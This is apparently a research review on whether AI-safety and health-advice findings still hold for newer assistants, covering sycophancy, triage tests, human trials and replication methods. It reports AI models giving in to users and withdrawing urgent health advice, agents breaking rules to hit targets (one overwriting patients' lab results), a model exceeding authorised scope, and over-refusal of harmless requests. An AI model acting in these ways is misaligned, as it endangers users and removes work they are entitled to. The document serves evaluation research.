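| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Between 2% and 8% of the false-fact cases count as failures because the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 turns.

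Tang and colleagues didn't test these models' predecessors, so their figures can't show whether sycophancy has increased or decreased. They do show that it was still common in models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way less often than Gemini at every test length, but its 25-turn rate of 65% is higher than Gemini's five-turn rate of 51%, so comparing those two figures would rank the models in the wrong order. Comparing a model with its predecessor could produce the same error if the tests differed in length.

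Some models in the study produced readable reasoning before each answer. In 50 to 89% of the analysed turns in which they gave way, that reasoning still contained the correct position. Better knowledge would presumably have made little difference in those cases. The study also included the two OLMo-3 7B assistants. On stereotypes, the reasoning version gave way more often than the ordinary one (62% against 44%), as Huang and Cai's results would suggest. On false facts, the two gave way almost equally often.

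A chatbot that gives in to a user can be dangerous when the subject is health. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. They ran each one on ChatGPT or Claude and again on MedGemma, an open medical model. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but some withdrew the advice to seek care when a simulated user played down the symptoms without adding new information. One agreed that reduced fetal movements at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal". A safety test of only the first answer would have missed this. UserTrace, the company that led the study, has an interest in promoting its testing method. The study also doesn't compare releases.

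### Replies to people in distress

More than 170 mental health experts worked on the October 2025 update that changed how ChatGPT replies to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder gives the results by topic, and the last column is derived from them.

| Topic | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, before | After | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
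|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | 94% |

None of these reductions falls within the 65 to 80% that OpenAI reported overall, so the company probably based that figure on a different measure. Replies about suicide improved least, and about one in 11 still fell short in the test. Test conversations may be harder than typical ones, so the share of replies that fall short in everyday use could be quite different.

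The Decoder also reports that outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 outputs, and that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. The second figure probably comes from the expert review. If so, the experts found a smaller improvement than the table suggests, though against an older model. OpenAI organised the review, set the standard and published the results, and no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. The nearest outside evidence is the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in ChatGPT-5 within two months, which gives some reason to doubt that any such improvement will last.

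A repeat study would also have to test the actual product, because some of the protection lies outside the model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that OpenAI had begun testing a system in ChatGPT that could switch sensitive messages to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 mid-chat. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which carry context about possible self-harm or harm to others through a conversation, because signs of risk may be spread over many messages.

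Emotional dependency had the highest score after the update, at 97%. A parent still relying on that figure a year later would have missed GPT-6 Luna's decline on emotional reliance among users under 18, although the two tests may not be comparable.

### Predecessors and successors on the same safety test

The cleanest way to tell whether a release is safer is to give the old and new models the same tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine product families. It tested agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer, rather than chat assistants. Each of 40 scenarios gave the agent a target that was easiest to reach by breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible, and MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of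 the other 25. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the agent was told to reach the target and one in which it only had an incentive to.

| Family | Versions | Runs with a violation, older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
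| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Violations fell in five families and rose in four, which is about the split chance would produce. With only about 80 runs per model, all of these changes except the rises for Grok and GPT could be due to chance. The results for severity are a little better, since it fell by more than chance would explain in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro.

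Four language models judged the runs, and no human checked their scores. Small details of the scenarios also strongly affected the results. The agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they prepared data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when they did a nearly identical task for a research grant. That difference is far larger than any between an old and a new model in the table, so researchers would learn little about a new release from a retest with even slightly different scenarios.

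Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found a more encouraging trend. They put 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 in control of a simulated hospital-room robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. The average violation rate was 54.4%, but newer models tended to have lower rates, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. The decline was consistent for Claude and GPT models but uneven for Gemini and Qwen.

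GPT models improved with each release on one test, while GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.1 on the other. The tests measure different behaviours. The hospital robot received openly harmful orders, and companies have trained their models to refuse such orders for years. The agents in the other test received legitimate tasks and broke the rules to complete them. A finding that a model family has become "safer" may therefore apply to only one of these behaviours.

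Fewer violations can also come with more refusals of harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models. By contrast, later Gemini models refused far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused 46.3%. Across all 72 models, violations and needless refusals were unrelated, but within the Claude and Gemini families, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless requests.

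Whether a model that refuses more requests is better overall than its predecessor depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. The new model complies with 10% of the harmful requests instead of 20%, but refuses 25% of the harmless ones instead of 5%. It then prevents one harmful action and refuses 198 more harmless requests. The change is an improvement only if that one action would have done more harm than the 198 refusals do. This could easily be true in a hospital, but it probably isn't for help with letters and homework.

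Nakao and Takemoto also tried a remedy like Keough's. They took the 17 models with the most violations and added a reminder to behave responsibly to their prompts, but the mean violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused 96.3% of harmless requests, up from 7.0%. A short instruction that nearly eliminates flattery in Gemini may do little to stop another model from following harmful orders, or may make it refuse most harmless requests.

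Companies sometimes discover before release that a new model is worse than its predecessor. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. The GPT-4o update, however, reached the public before OpenAI withdrew it. Comparisons of released models leave out the failures that companies catch before release, so they probably understate how often a new round of training makes a model worse.

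## Trials with people: what carries over to newer assistants

An assistant can give a correct answer without helping the user, who may misunderstand the answer, ignore it or have left out an important detail. Tests that only grade answers don't detect this. Trials with people can, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers rarely repeat them on newer models.

### The Oxford health trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe a trial they ran from Oxford between 21 August and 14 October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each up to two scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so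 participants had to work out what was important.

Participants chose what to do from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from a list that four other doctors had compiled.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web) or a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

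| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

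The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that at most about 48% of the control group succeeded. The groups didn't differ detectably in how well they chose what to do. About 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

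In these scenarios, the assistants did not improve people's decisions and made them worse at identifying what might be wrong. But nobody in the trial was ill, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may ask about their own health differently.

### Where the correct answers got lost

The table shows two separate losses. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on their own, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Participants then included one in their final answer at most half as often as the assistant had mentioned one. Written as a product, the result is

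0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

where 0.72 is the share of the models' success that survived the conversation and 0.50 is the share that survived the participant's choice. The last factor is an upper limit, because some participants may have thought of the right condition themselves.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the drop in performance when people converse with a model. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message lacked information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pains but did not say where they were or how often they came, and the assistant suggested indigestion.

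The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the assistant began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One assistant recommended calling the Australian emergency number. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a good reason to treat the two messages differently, but GPT-4o could have asked the first person about it.

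Participants then had to choose among the assistant's suggestions. The assistants mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than they would have by picking suggestions at random.

If an assistant asked such good questions that nothing got lost in the conversation, but people still adopted only half of its correct suggestions, they would name a relevant condition in 0.949 × 0.50 ≈ 47% of cases, about as often as the control group. If they adopted 75%, the figure would be 71%. The two factors probably affect each other, since an assistant that knew all the symptoms might list fewer wrong conditions, which would make the choice easier.

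### The objection that the models were outdated

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and the paper appeared on 9 February 2026, so its model age was 637 days. This is almost exactly the median of seven quarters that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found for medical trials. The choice of model accounts for little of the delay, because GPT-4o was only 100 days old when the trial began. The tests took another 54 days, and analysis, writing, peer review and publication took the remaining 483.

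Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, objected that the participants had used only these three models, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. Axios added that ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2 and that Command R+ is much less prominent than Claude or Gemini. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, similarly said in The Star's article that current models are significantly better at health questions.

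Bean and colleagues expected this objection. They write in their paper that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, said of the result in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it."

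The results on naming conditions support Mahdi. The models already succeeded 94.9% of the time on their own, and raising that to 100% without changing anything else would lift the participants' result from 34% to 36%. Knowing more medicine would therefore hardly help. Newer models would have to be better at talking to people. The differences between the three models also support this. Command R+ was the weakest on its own but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

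Roose's objection is stronger for the choice of what to do, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time and had plenty of room to improve. But the evidence that newer models choose better is weak. In one test condition of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0% of 112 responses and GPT-5 in 45.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both recognised all 28 emergencies but tended to overstate the urgency of the other cases.

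HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a similar pattern in a study of general medical cases. Only a few models, including o3 and GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment, and the rest always referred the patient to a professional. The researcher Marvin Kopka concluded that newer models don't automatically give better answers to the questions that matter to patients. Too much caution wastes appointments, but it might also offset people's tendency to underestimate their symptoms. Only a trial with people could show which effect is larger.

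Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with models from 2025 or 2026. Most of the newer evidence, including a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, comes from written cases without human users. Using simulated patients doesn't solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real participants did. They also succeeded and failed on different scenarios than real participants, so the simulation didn't show which scenarios people would find hard.

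### Whether asking questions would help

According to The Star, Andrew Bean told The New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. Asking them is the most obvious way for a newer assistant to learn the missing symptoms. OpenAI says current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version was. That could mean an increase from 2% of replies to 12% or from 15% to 90%, and the figure doesn't show whether the questions are good.

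People seem to like it when an assistant asks about their situation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe a Google experiment in which 130 people discussed their own health questions with two assistants, in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version the researchers had trained to ask such questions. Participants rated the second as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns. However, the researchers measured people's opinions, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

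A small test of newer models suggests that assistants still often give advice too early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave four written cases to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They ran the test on 28 July 2026. Each case opened with a vague message, such as one in which the patient reported vomiting and blamed food poisoning. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Many of the replies also contained questions, but a person in pain might stop reading before reaching them.

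Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask about the symptoms first. None of the 12 first replies now began with home care, but the models still didn't always ask the most important question. In the vomiting case, the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. When a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. By contrast, the patient's recent long car journey, which suggested a blood clot, came up in all six conversations about a sore calf.

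Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. As in the Oxford trial, the models had the medical knowledge but lacked key facts about the patient. With four cases and one run per model and condition, the test can't show how common the problem is. It also didn't include GPT-4o, so it can't show whether newer models ask better questions than the ones in the Oxford trial.

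Good questions may also have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling an installation two weeks away when the deadline was one week.

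| Result | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Among the people who answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood, so they check less.

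In the Oxford trial, people adopted too few of the correct suggestions, so accepting more might have helped them. If the percentages from the table applied to an assistant that is right in 90 of 100 cases, asking questions would lead people to accept about 13.5 more correct answers and 1.3 more faulty ones. For an assistant that is right only half the time, the figures would be 7.5 and 6.5. The value of the questions depends on how accurate the assistant is and how much harm an accepted error does. The percentages come from shopping and travel tasks, where people may check answers less carefully than they would for a question about chest pain.

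A better model could therefore probably recover many of the missing symptoms and offer fewer wrong suggestions. It could also put its advice in a clearer order. It can't make people read the whole reply, check it or follow it. Those parts of the Oxford result are more likely to hold for a current assistant, though nobody has measured how much more likely.

### METR's repeated trial

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, has done for programmers what nobody seems to have done for patients. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, chance decided whether they could use AI. When they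 could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. People can therefore be wrong even about whether an assistant helps them, so satisfaction ratings like those in the Google experiment call for caution.

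Becker and colleagues wrote that the result didn't rule out a benefit from later models in exactly the same setting. METR began a second trial in August 2025 to test whether they helped. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones used the latest tools on more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
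| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result alone proves that AI saved time.

The evidence for a change between the trials is stronger. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of about 31%. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a 95% interval of 5% to 50% for the drop. Six developers didn't return, which complicates the comparison because those who did may already have been the ones who benefited most from AI. Even so, the 19% slowdown probably didn't apply to the tools that were current in early 2026.

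### When people refuse to work without AI

METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to the size of the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline.

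Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving across all 100 tasks is 18.5%. If the developer keeps 20 of the tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the average saving across the remaining 80 is 10.6%. As AI gets better at those remaining tasks, the developer may want to keep more of them out.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because similar developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. If developers hold back tasks on which they merely enjoy using AI, the estimates may be roughly right.

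Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also did other work while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

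METR is considering higher pay, shorter trials and fixed tasks that everyone has to complete. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would be even less likely to join.

A repeat of the Oxford trial would face a similar difficulty. In 2024 most people in the control group searched the web, and AI summaries above the search results were still uncommon. If the control group could again use any source they liked, many would probably ask ChatGPT. The trial would then partly compare one assistant with another, and a small difference between the groups could simply reflect their use of similar tools. If the researchers banned AI, the people most used to it might refuse to take part, and the control group would no longer show what people normally do.

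### How users change

Practice can make the same assistant more useful. In METR's first trial, 93% of the developers had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. By the second trial, some developers had begun to choose tasks that suited AI. Health users may also improve with practice. Several Oxford participants mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could explain a symptom, which limited what the assistant could tell them. People who have learned to describe all their symptoms first will probably get better advice from any model.

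Medical knowledge may help too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. The students with the model may have known which details to give it and which suggestions to take seriously. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

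Trust can change in either direction. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one wrote that the AI had seemed confident, while another had withheld information to test its suggestions. After a year of mostly correct answers, a suspicious user may stop testing. Asking people how much they trust an assistant may not show that they have stopped. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions checked less but reported the same general trust as the others. Of all 180 participants, 143 said they always or often checked the details when using AI in daily life.

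An assistant's emotional effects depend most on its users' habits. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At first, the voice versions seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less with other people.

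That last result doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use beyond a short daily minimum, so lonely people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off.

A company's own test of a new model also can't show whether the findings about GPT-4o still hold. OpenAI's results on emotional reliance for GPT-6 Luna presumably come from grading the model's replies. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for several weeks again. Many of those people would have used assistants for years, so a different result could come from the new model or from their longer experience.

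The same ambiguity affects trials that find no improvement. Let a be the share of cases in which an assistant is right, and c the share of its errors that the user catches and corrects. The user ends up with the right answer in

a + (1 − a) × c

of cases. Suppose that an older assistant is right 70% of the time and its users correct two thirds of its errors. They end up right in 90% of cases. Its successor is right 85% of the time, but its users have come to trust it and correct only one third of its errors. They also end up right in 90% of cases. A trial would find no difference, although the model has improved a lot. The same result would appear if neither the model nor its users had changed.

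Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the old and new models to similar people at the same time. Any difference between the groups comes from the models. If today's users do better or worse with the old model than the original participants did, the people or the conditions of the trial have probably changed. The weights of Llama 3 are public, so a team could still include it in a repeat of the Oxford trial.

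## Repeating an old test on a current assistant

Giving an old and a new model to similar people takes months, but if a test only grades answers, a team can often repeat it within days. If the result changes, the team has to work out whether the new model or something else in the test caused the difference.

### The order of the runs

1. Get the original cases, exact prompts and scoring rules, and the old answers if the researchers published them.
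2. Run the old snapshot again, if the company still offers it. A score clearly different from the published one means that the repeat differs from the original study in some way the team hasn't noticed.
3. Run the successor with the same prompts, settings and scoring.
4. Change the configuration one setting at a time until it matches what people use, with the app's own instructions, web search, memory and ordinary wording.

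The difference between the published result and the current assistant's result then has three parts:

current − published = (old model rerun − published) + (successor in old configuration − old model rerun) + (successor in current configuration − successor in old configuration)

Suppose a study reported an error rate of 40% for an old model. When a team repeats the test, the old model makes errors in 34% of cases, its successor in 24%, and the successor in the app in 31%. The overall fall from 40% to 31% is 9 percentage points. Unnoticed differences in the test lowered the rate by 6 points, the new model lowered it by 10, and the app's configuration raised it by 7. If the team hadn't rerun the old model, it would have credited the new model with a fall of 16 points.

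### A test of emergency advice

A 2026 study of health advice and its replication show how hard it can be to repeat a test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, five team members entered 960 prompts on its website, each in a new conversation. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5 mini in a thinking mode.

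The prompts came from 30 medical scenarios. The researchers wrote each scenario with and without measurements such as laboratory results, which made 60 cases. Each case had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department immediately. The prompt required it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Three doctors had already agreed on the right answers.

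Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the single right answer. Two described a worsening asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In 33 of its 64 responses to these vignettes (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors had.

| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | with measurements | 13 of 16 |
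| Asthma attack | symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | both | 0 of 128 |

The researchers added the last row on 27 January, after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. They acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model by then. With these cases included, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail a real user, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

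The same reviewer objected that people don't write such prompts and suggested letting the assistant answer freely. In their published reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues defended the letters as a reproducible way to grade answers. They said they had tried no other wording and added the format to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real users give less complete information, so the true error rate was probably at least as high.

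### The replication

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 vignettes, through their APIs and in four formats. Two of the formats used vignettes rewritten in a patient's words, with no facts added or removed. Where the models answered in prose, separate runs of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 converted the answers into letters.

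| Wording | Answer | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, in the original format | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's words | free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's words | letter only | 21% | 84.4% |

The format made a difference of less than 6 points across all 60 vignettes, but on the emergencies, the highest under-triage rate was three times the lowest.

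Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage in the third row received a C. For the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. None of the four letters fits that advice. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often chose C. A doctor who reviewed two answers to the symptoms-only emergencies also read them as C but considered both appropriate and safe.

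### Why the result stays open

The replication doesn't refute the original finding, because it didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in the researchers' region. An API model without the product's instructions and safeguards may behave differently. The six models also didn't include GPT-5 mini, so the replication skipped the second step of the procedure, and we can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of a different set-up in its results.

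The replication also used only the reference variant of each vignette, a white man with no trouble getting care and nobody playing down his symptoms. ChatGPT Health itself had under-triaged only one of the four reference prompts for emergencies, or 25%. For the asthma vignette without measurements, the reference prompt happened to be the only one of 16 that received the right answer. The replication's 17% should therefore be compared with 25%, not 51.6%, but four answers are too few for a useful comparison.

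The 50% also doesn't confirm the original 51.6%, although the figures are close. Much of the 50% came from converting conditional advice into a single letter, a step the original study didn't need. It is unclear how much, because the models wrote new answers for each format, and being asked for a letter may have changed what they recommended.

The newer models did repeat one failure. In the original format, they gave the asthma vignette without measurements a C in 8 of 12 runs, their only errors on the four emergencies. But doctors disagree about whether C is an error. The three in the original study required D, while the one who audited the replication did not.

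Ramaswamy and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the replication. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. The product has changed since their study. In June, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health tests (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). The most useful next test would be to run the 64 original emergency prompts on ChatGPT's current health product, which would take a small team less than a day, and then to repeat them in free text with doctors grading the answers.

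### Changing one thing at a time

In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models 17 new scenarios. The models did better with natural messages than with the exam format (70.1% against 63.6%), and an early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restored their performance. However, the natural messages had no system instruction or set answer format, and half of them also left out some medical details. When the researchers kept the facts fixed in the second experiment, the models did slightly worse with natural messages and free answers than with the original prompts, and the researchers withdrew the general claim.

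Changing one setting at a time can still mislead if the effect of one setting depends on another. In the table above, the patient's wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the models answered with a letter and lowered it by 1.9 points when they answered freely. A team that tested the new wording with only one answer format and assumed the result held for the other would have got the direction wrong. When two settings seem likely to interact, all four combinations of old and new settings are worth testing.

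An assistant's instructions can matter as much as the wording of the question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried a long instruction telling the models to reason like an experienced clinician and choose one of four levels of urgency. Compared with the letter-only format, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant but fell from 81.7% to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results come from a single run, but they are a good reason to test the actual app before judging it.

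Ordinary use also involves more than one message. About 60% of the free-text answers advised seeking more urgent care if something the model didn't know turned out to be true, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask questions and get the same facts. Such a script would let the assistant finish giving its advice, though it wouldn't replace a trial with human users.

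### Choosing cases for a bridge test

Repeating all 960 prompts after every release would be wasteful. Iacono recommends choosing a small set in advance from the cases most likely to change the conclusion: those near a threshold, difficult ones, important kinds of failure and cases where safety is at stake. For the triage study, a bridge test might include these:

| Reason for including the case | Example | Result in January 2026 |
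|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | ketoacidosis with measurements | 5 of 16 under-triaged |
| Difficult | asthma with symptoms only | 15 of 16 under-triaged |
| Serious failure | suicidal thoughts with an identified method, plus normal laboratory results | crisis-line banner in 0 of 16 |
| Previously correct | stroke and the other textbook emergencies | 0 of 128 under-triaged |
| Opposite error | minor complaints with symptoms only | 61 of 64 over-triaged |

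The ketoacidosis case is useful because the old assistant's answers varied, so even a small change in the model could shift the result. The asthma case would show a larger improvement. The banner is a product feature, so testers can check it only in the app. In January, it appeared in all 16 variants of one suicide scenario that included no laboratory results.

The last two rows add to Iacono's list. Without them, a bridge test could detect improvement but not new failures, and an assistant that told everyone to go to hospital would pass. The rows are more important because two releases with similar average scores can fail on different questions, as Huang and Cai found for sycophancy.

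Choosing only cases that the old model failed can also make an unchanged model seem to improve. Suppose a model fails each of 100 cases 30% of the time, at random. One run produces about 30 failures. If those 30 become the bridge test, the same model will fail only about nine of them the next time, and its failure rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 30%. The team can detect this effect by running the old snapshot again on the chosen cases. If the old snapshot is gone, the team can add cases chosen at random.

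Iacono also advises publishing the result as a dated supplement, whether it weakens, reverses or supports the original conclusion. Nobody has established how well a small bridge test predicts the result of a full repeat, so it is best to treat a surprising result as a reason to run more cases.

### How many cases are enough

A bridge test with no failures doesn't prove that failures have stopped. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is

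(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

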